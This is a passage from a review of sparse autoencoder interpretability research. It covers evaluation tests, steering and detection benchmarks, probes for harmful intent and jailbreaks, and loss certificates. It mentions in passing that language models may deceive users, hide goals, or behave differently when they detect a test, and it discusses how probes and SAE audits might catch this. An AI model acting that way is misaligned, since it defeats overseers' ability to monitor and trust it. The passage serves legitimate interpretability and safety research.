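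Sparse probing was more reliable, but its scores can approach the maximum even when SAEs differ in how closely they match the true features. With 16 latents, almost every synthetic SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarities with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit. With one latent, the original version is so noisy that the headline gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-SAE experiment would be too small to trust from single runs.

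The tests were also poor at comparing similar SAEs. The audit compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, as researchers do when tuning a design, and trained each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several tests, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Finally, the audit corrupted a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent still activated on the same inputs but added an unrelated direction to the reconstruction. The other had entirely random weights, with the threshold set to keep L0 the same.

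| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Probing and explanation scores don't depend on the decoder, so an SAE could have every decoder direction wrong and still get the same scores. Random weights lowered both scores, but to levels that someone without this comparison might attribute to a mediocre SAE.

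### Which tests could detect recovery?

Testing whether an SAE has recovered the real features requires comparing its latents with known features, which for now is possible only with synthetic data. The comparison has to include when each latent is active as well as its decoder direction, because comparing directions alone can miss absorption.

On a language model, the available tests can show that an SAE has failed to recover the real features, but they can't confirm that it has succeeded. Each test detects a different failure. Probing can reveal that an encoder detects none of the labelled concepts. RAVEL can reveal that a decoder writes the wrong directions, though a decoder can pass with large errors in each one. Disagreement between runs can reveal missed features. Measuring reconstruction detects few failures, because a large dictionary can fit activations with almost any directions.

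Frozen versions show how much of a test score an SAE can get without learning features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three alongside any new SAE, with several seeds, and comparing their scores with the SAE's on each test separately. If the SAE scored much higher, that would be evidence that training found something the test depends on. It would not show that each latent stands for one feature, because latents that hedge or absorb would also beat random ones.

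## Would recovered features make interpretation more trustworthy?

Recovered features would make interpretation somewhat more trustworthy, but a recovery theorem is only part of the support for a claim about a model. Researchers must also label the latent correctly and show that the model uses its direction. Experiments on language models suggest that many claims fail at those two steps. Simpler methods not designed to recover features have mostly outperformed SAEs at steering and detection.

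### From a direction to a claim about the model

Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "deception" that is active while a model answers a question, and a reader concludes that the model is deceiving the user. This conclusion is sound only if four things are true.

| What must be true | How it could fail | Does a recovery theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The latent's direction matches a feature | It points between deception and fiction | Partly: some latent matches each feature, but perhaps not this one |
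| The latent's value is right on this input | A more specific latent, for flattery, has taken over | Not in Chen and colleagues' theorem |
| The label describes the feature | The feature stands for text *about* deception | No |
| The model uses the direction to produce its answer | No later layer acts on it | No |

Nelson and colleagues cover both the values and the directions, but they prove only that two runs agree, and only when reconstruction error is very low.

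A wrong label can seriously mislead researchers even when recovery is perfect. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature for text about deception and has the right value on every input. A researcher looks at the texts that activate it most, finds spy stories and phishing emails, and labels it "deception". The label would pass the usual test, because it predicts quite well where the latent is active. The researcher then uses the latent to check 10,000 of the model's answers for deception. Suppose 300 answers mention lies or fraud, the model deceives the user in 100, and 30 answers fall in both groups. The latent flags 300 answers, of which 270 are false alarms, and misses 70 of the 100 deceptions.

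Recovery would still help the reader find out what went wrong. With an ordinary SAE, the false alarms could mean the label is wrong or the latent mixes deception with something else. If the reader knew that this latent matched a single feature, they would only need a better label.

A researcher can test whether the model uses the direction by setting the latent to zero on deceptive answers. If the model then answers honestly, the direction affects the behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to produce the same answer.

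### The case for a guarantee

Chen and colleagues present their recovery guarantee as a step towards more transparent and trustworthy AI systems. The argument is strongest for explanations, because if a learned direction is wrong, even careful labelling and tests of its effects will only describe a mixture of features.

Nelson and colleagues ask only that training runs agree with each other, which they call the "bare minimum". They are concerned with explanations and also with scientists who use latents as variables in statistical tests. If the latents differ from run to run, the power of those tests changes too.

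That minimum matters less for steering or for detecting a known concept, where users can check the result directly. For those uses, it makes sense to compare sparse autoencoders with other methods that do the same job.

### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. Its 500 concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples, some with the concept and some without.

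The detection test measured how often a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In the steering test, each method pushed the model towards the concept while the model followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

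| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

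The last two rows help distinguish bad labels from bad latents. Choosing latents with the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so latents that tracked the concepts usually existed, but the published labels didn't identify them. Wu and colleagues agree that the labels are partly to blame, since automatic labelling tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Still, 0.917 is barely better than counting words, which requires no access to the model's activations.

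Choosing latents with examples instead of by label improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes showed a larger gap, with almost the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. A direction that detects a concept well is therefore often poor at making the model express it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents on Gemma-2-9B with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, screened out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

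On several of the 11 forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher overall, but only slightly higher on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears in the answer. Steering worked almost as well when latents weren't screened for their effects on the output, so a close match between a latent and a tag was by itself a fairly good sign that the latent could control the concept.

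This is encouraging, but it concerns the best few dozen matches from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, which is closer to the task of finding a latent for a specific concept such as "deception". The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags, which suggests they were easier targets.

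Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it over prompting for practical use, but they value it as a check on labels. If raising the activation of a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably not just an accident of the texts used to choose it.

### Do SAE latents make better detectors?

Detection with a probe is a fairer comparison in one respect, because methods with and without SAEs can both use labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the model's activations, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and mainly Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The activation probes used five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

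The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs seemed more likely to help when data were poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did not improve the average in any of these settings.

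One apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when the baselines were given the same input. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and those that used the whole text beat them on 19.6%. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Several latents had misleading labels. One identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A "deception" latent could similarly fail to activate on deception in another language.

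Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They had expected SAEs to do well on the second set, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

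A linear probe on the activations generalized better than probes on SAE latents, scoring 0.999 on the new data. Probes on single latents couldn't fit even the training data, while probes on about 20 latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

### Would perfect features have won?

These results count against current SAEs as detectors. They are weaker evidence about what a recovery guarantee would add, because nobody knows whether these SAEs had recovered the right features. Smith and colleagues list several explanations for their result, with different implications for recovery.

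Better recovery would help if the SAE had missed or distorted some of the features that make up harmful intent. There is some evidence that it did. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost only 0.002 on ordinary test data but 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for the jailbreaks.

But harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, because it depends partly on what the people who labelled the data regard as harmful. A perfect SAE might then spread the concept over hundreds of latents, and a probe limited to 20 would still fail. A perfect SAE would also have latents for accidental patterns in the training data, and a probe could pick those. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* concedes that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

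Either way, a linear probe is the practical choice for someone who has labelled examples of a known concept. It takes little compute to train, and Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### One latent, several effects

Most of these tests cover one concept at a time, so they can't show whether changing a concept disturbs others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also correlate two properties, for example by making science sentences mostly positive. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations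 from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The latents' activation patterns looked good. Most latents responded to only one of the properties, and simple classifiers could predict each property from the code almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each property was spread over several latents, and a classifier usually needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

The researchers then took the latent that correlated best with each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal level. Probes on the model's last layer measured how far each property had changed. Because most latents responded to one property, Mueller and colleagues expected them to affect one property. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the total change in all the values of the other three properties. These are the averages when two of the properties had a correlation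 of only 0.1:

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SAE trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each case has seven to nine unrelated values, so a score of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value changed about half as much as the intended one. At a score of 0.84, it changed about a seventh as much as the intended one. Some latents scored much better than average, so selective control was possible for a few of the properties.

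The side effects arose because each latent had several effects of its own, not because latents interfered with each other. Steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

The intervention was very strong, and a gentler one might have been more selective. The sentences were also simple, and the study measured probe readings rather than changes in what the model writes. It also didn't test perfect recovery, because the SAEs had split each property among several latents. Still, it undermines the common inference that if a latent is active only on deceptive text, switching it off would remove deception and leave everything else alone.

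### What a certificate for an SAE certifies

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a different kind of guarantee. It applies to an SAE that someone has already trained, and it needs no assumptions about features. They replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the remaining layers run as usual. The result is a proxy for the model. They then use the proxy to derive an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss, $R(M)$:

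$$R(M) \;\le\; R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(h)$ is the loss of the proxy when it is restricted to a fixed pool of latents, those that were active on an earlier sample of text. The gap $\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the model and the unrestricted proxy. The last term accounts for new text that activates a latent outside the pool, which happens with probability $\eta$ and changes the loss by at most $\Delta$.

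For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the measured values give

$$6.21 + 0.92 + 17 \times 0.0029 \approx 7.2 \text{ bits per token.}$$

The model's actual loss was about 5.3 bits. Measurements on a finite sample need an extra margin, which brought the limit to 7.9 bits with 10,000 test sequences. The table gives the results for all three models at smaller sample sizes. (The losses are higher than usual because the method mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing to keep the loss bounded.)

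| Model | Test sequences | Measured loss | Limit from testing the model directly | Limit through the SAE | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

A stricter version, which holds for every pool of the same size, gives limits of 13.96, 16.91 and 16.46 bits. For the two larger models, these limits are only slightly better than guessing.

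Testing the model directly always gives a tighter limit on its loss than going through the SAE, so the SAE limit is useful only as a measure of how much the SAE preserves. It is loose partly because it counts the loss that reconstruction adds twice. If reconstruction adds 0.9 bits, those bits appear in both the proxy's loss and the gap.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing. This is a low bar, since layer 20 of Llama-3-8B passes with enough data, with a certificate of 12.5 bits, even though the proxy and the model agreed on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can't pass with any amount of data. The procedure may be partly responsible, because it keeps the 64 largest latent values even if the SAE was trained with a different rule. The choice of layer made much less difference on GPT-2 Small.

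The certificate covers the model's predictions but not what the latents mean, as the researchers say. Swapping the labels "deception" and "cookery", or replacing all the labels with nonsense, would leave every number in the formula unchanged. An SAE without any meaningful latents could also get an excellent certificate. For example, the copying SAE described at the start would have a gap of zero if enough latents could be active.

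A bad certificate is more informative than a good one. If the proxy can't predict text, an explanation based on that SAE's latents misses much of what the model uses at that layer.

### Using SAEs to find things to check

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. An SAE trains without labelled examples, unlike a linear probe, which needs examples of a concept someone already has in mind.

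In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless requests before training their final probes. One of the best seemed to detect question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. The team removed differences of this kind from the data, so the SAE contributed to the success of the linear probes that later outperformed it.

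*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar faults in published datasets. In one, which mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two with a score of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent repeatedly conflicted with the labels. Three language models then labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the official one on 25%. The researchers later found both faults with an ordinary linear classifier, so SAEs were convenient but not essential.

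None of these discoveries depended on a recovery guarantee. The researchers used the latent only to decide where to look and then confirmed the finding by examining the data, so a wrong label would have wasted a few minutes.

Recovery matters most when a search finds nothing. If an auditor looks through an SAE's latents for signs of a hidden goal and sees none, that is reassuring only if the SAE would have had a latent for such a goal. Recovery is also hardest to guarantee in this case, because a hidden goal may rarely be active, and both theory and training do worst on rare features.

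The main interpretability teams now hold different views of SAEs. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own results and the negative findings on steering, probing and removing knowledge. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, but doubted that SAEs would transform the field and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Neel Nanda, a senior member of the team, went further in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless in work on models that behave differently when they detect a test. He said that a direction calculated from the difference in activations between two prompts did work. The probing researchers were more open to further work, writing in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on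 SAE Probing* that a future form of SAE might prove useful even if current ones are not.

Anthropic still develops SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them "a valuable tool" and introduce a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. The company has also looked for easier ways to read activations. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that its researchers learned a great deal from SAEs but that such tools "don't speak for themselves", and presents a method that turns activations directly into text. That may make labelling easier, though a fluent description can also be wrong. Anthropic is also studying whether the model uses a direction. In preliminary work in the May *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.
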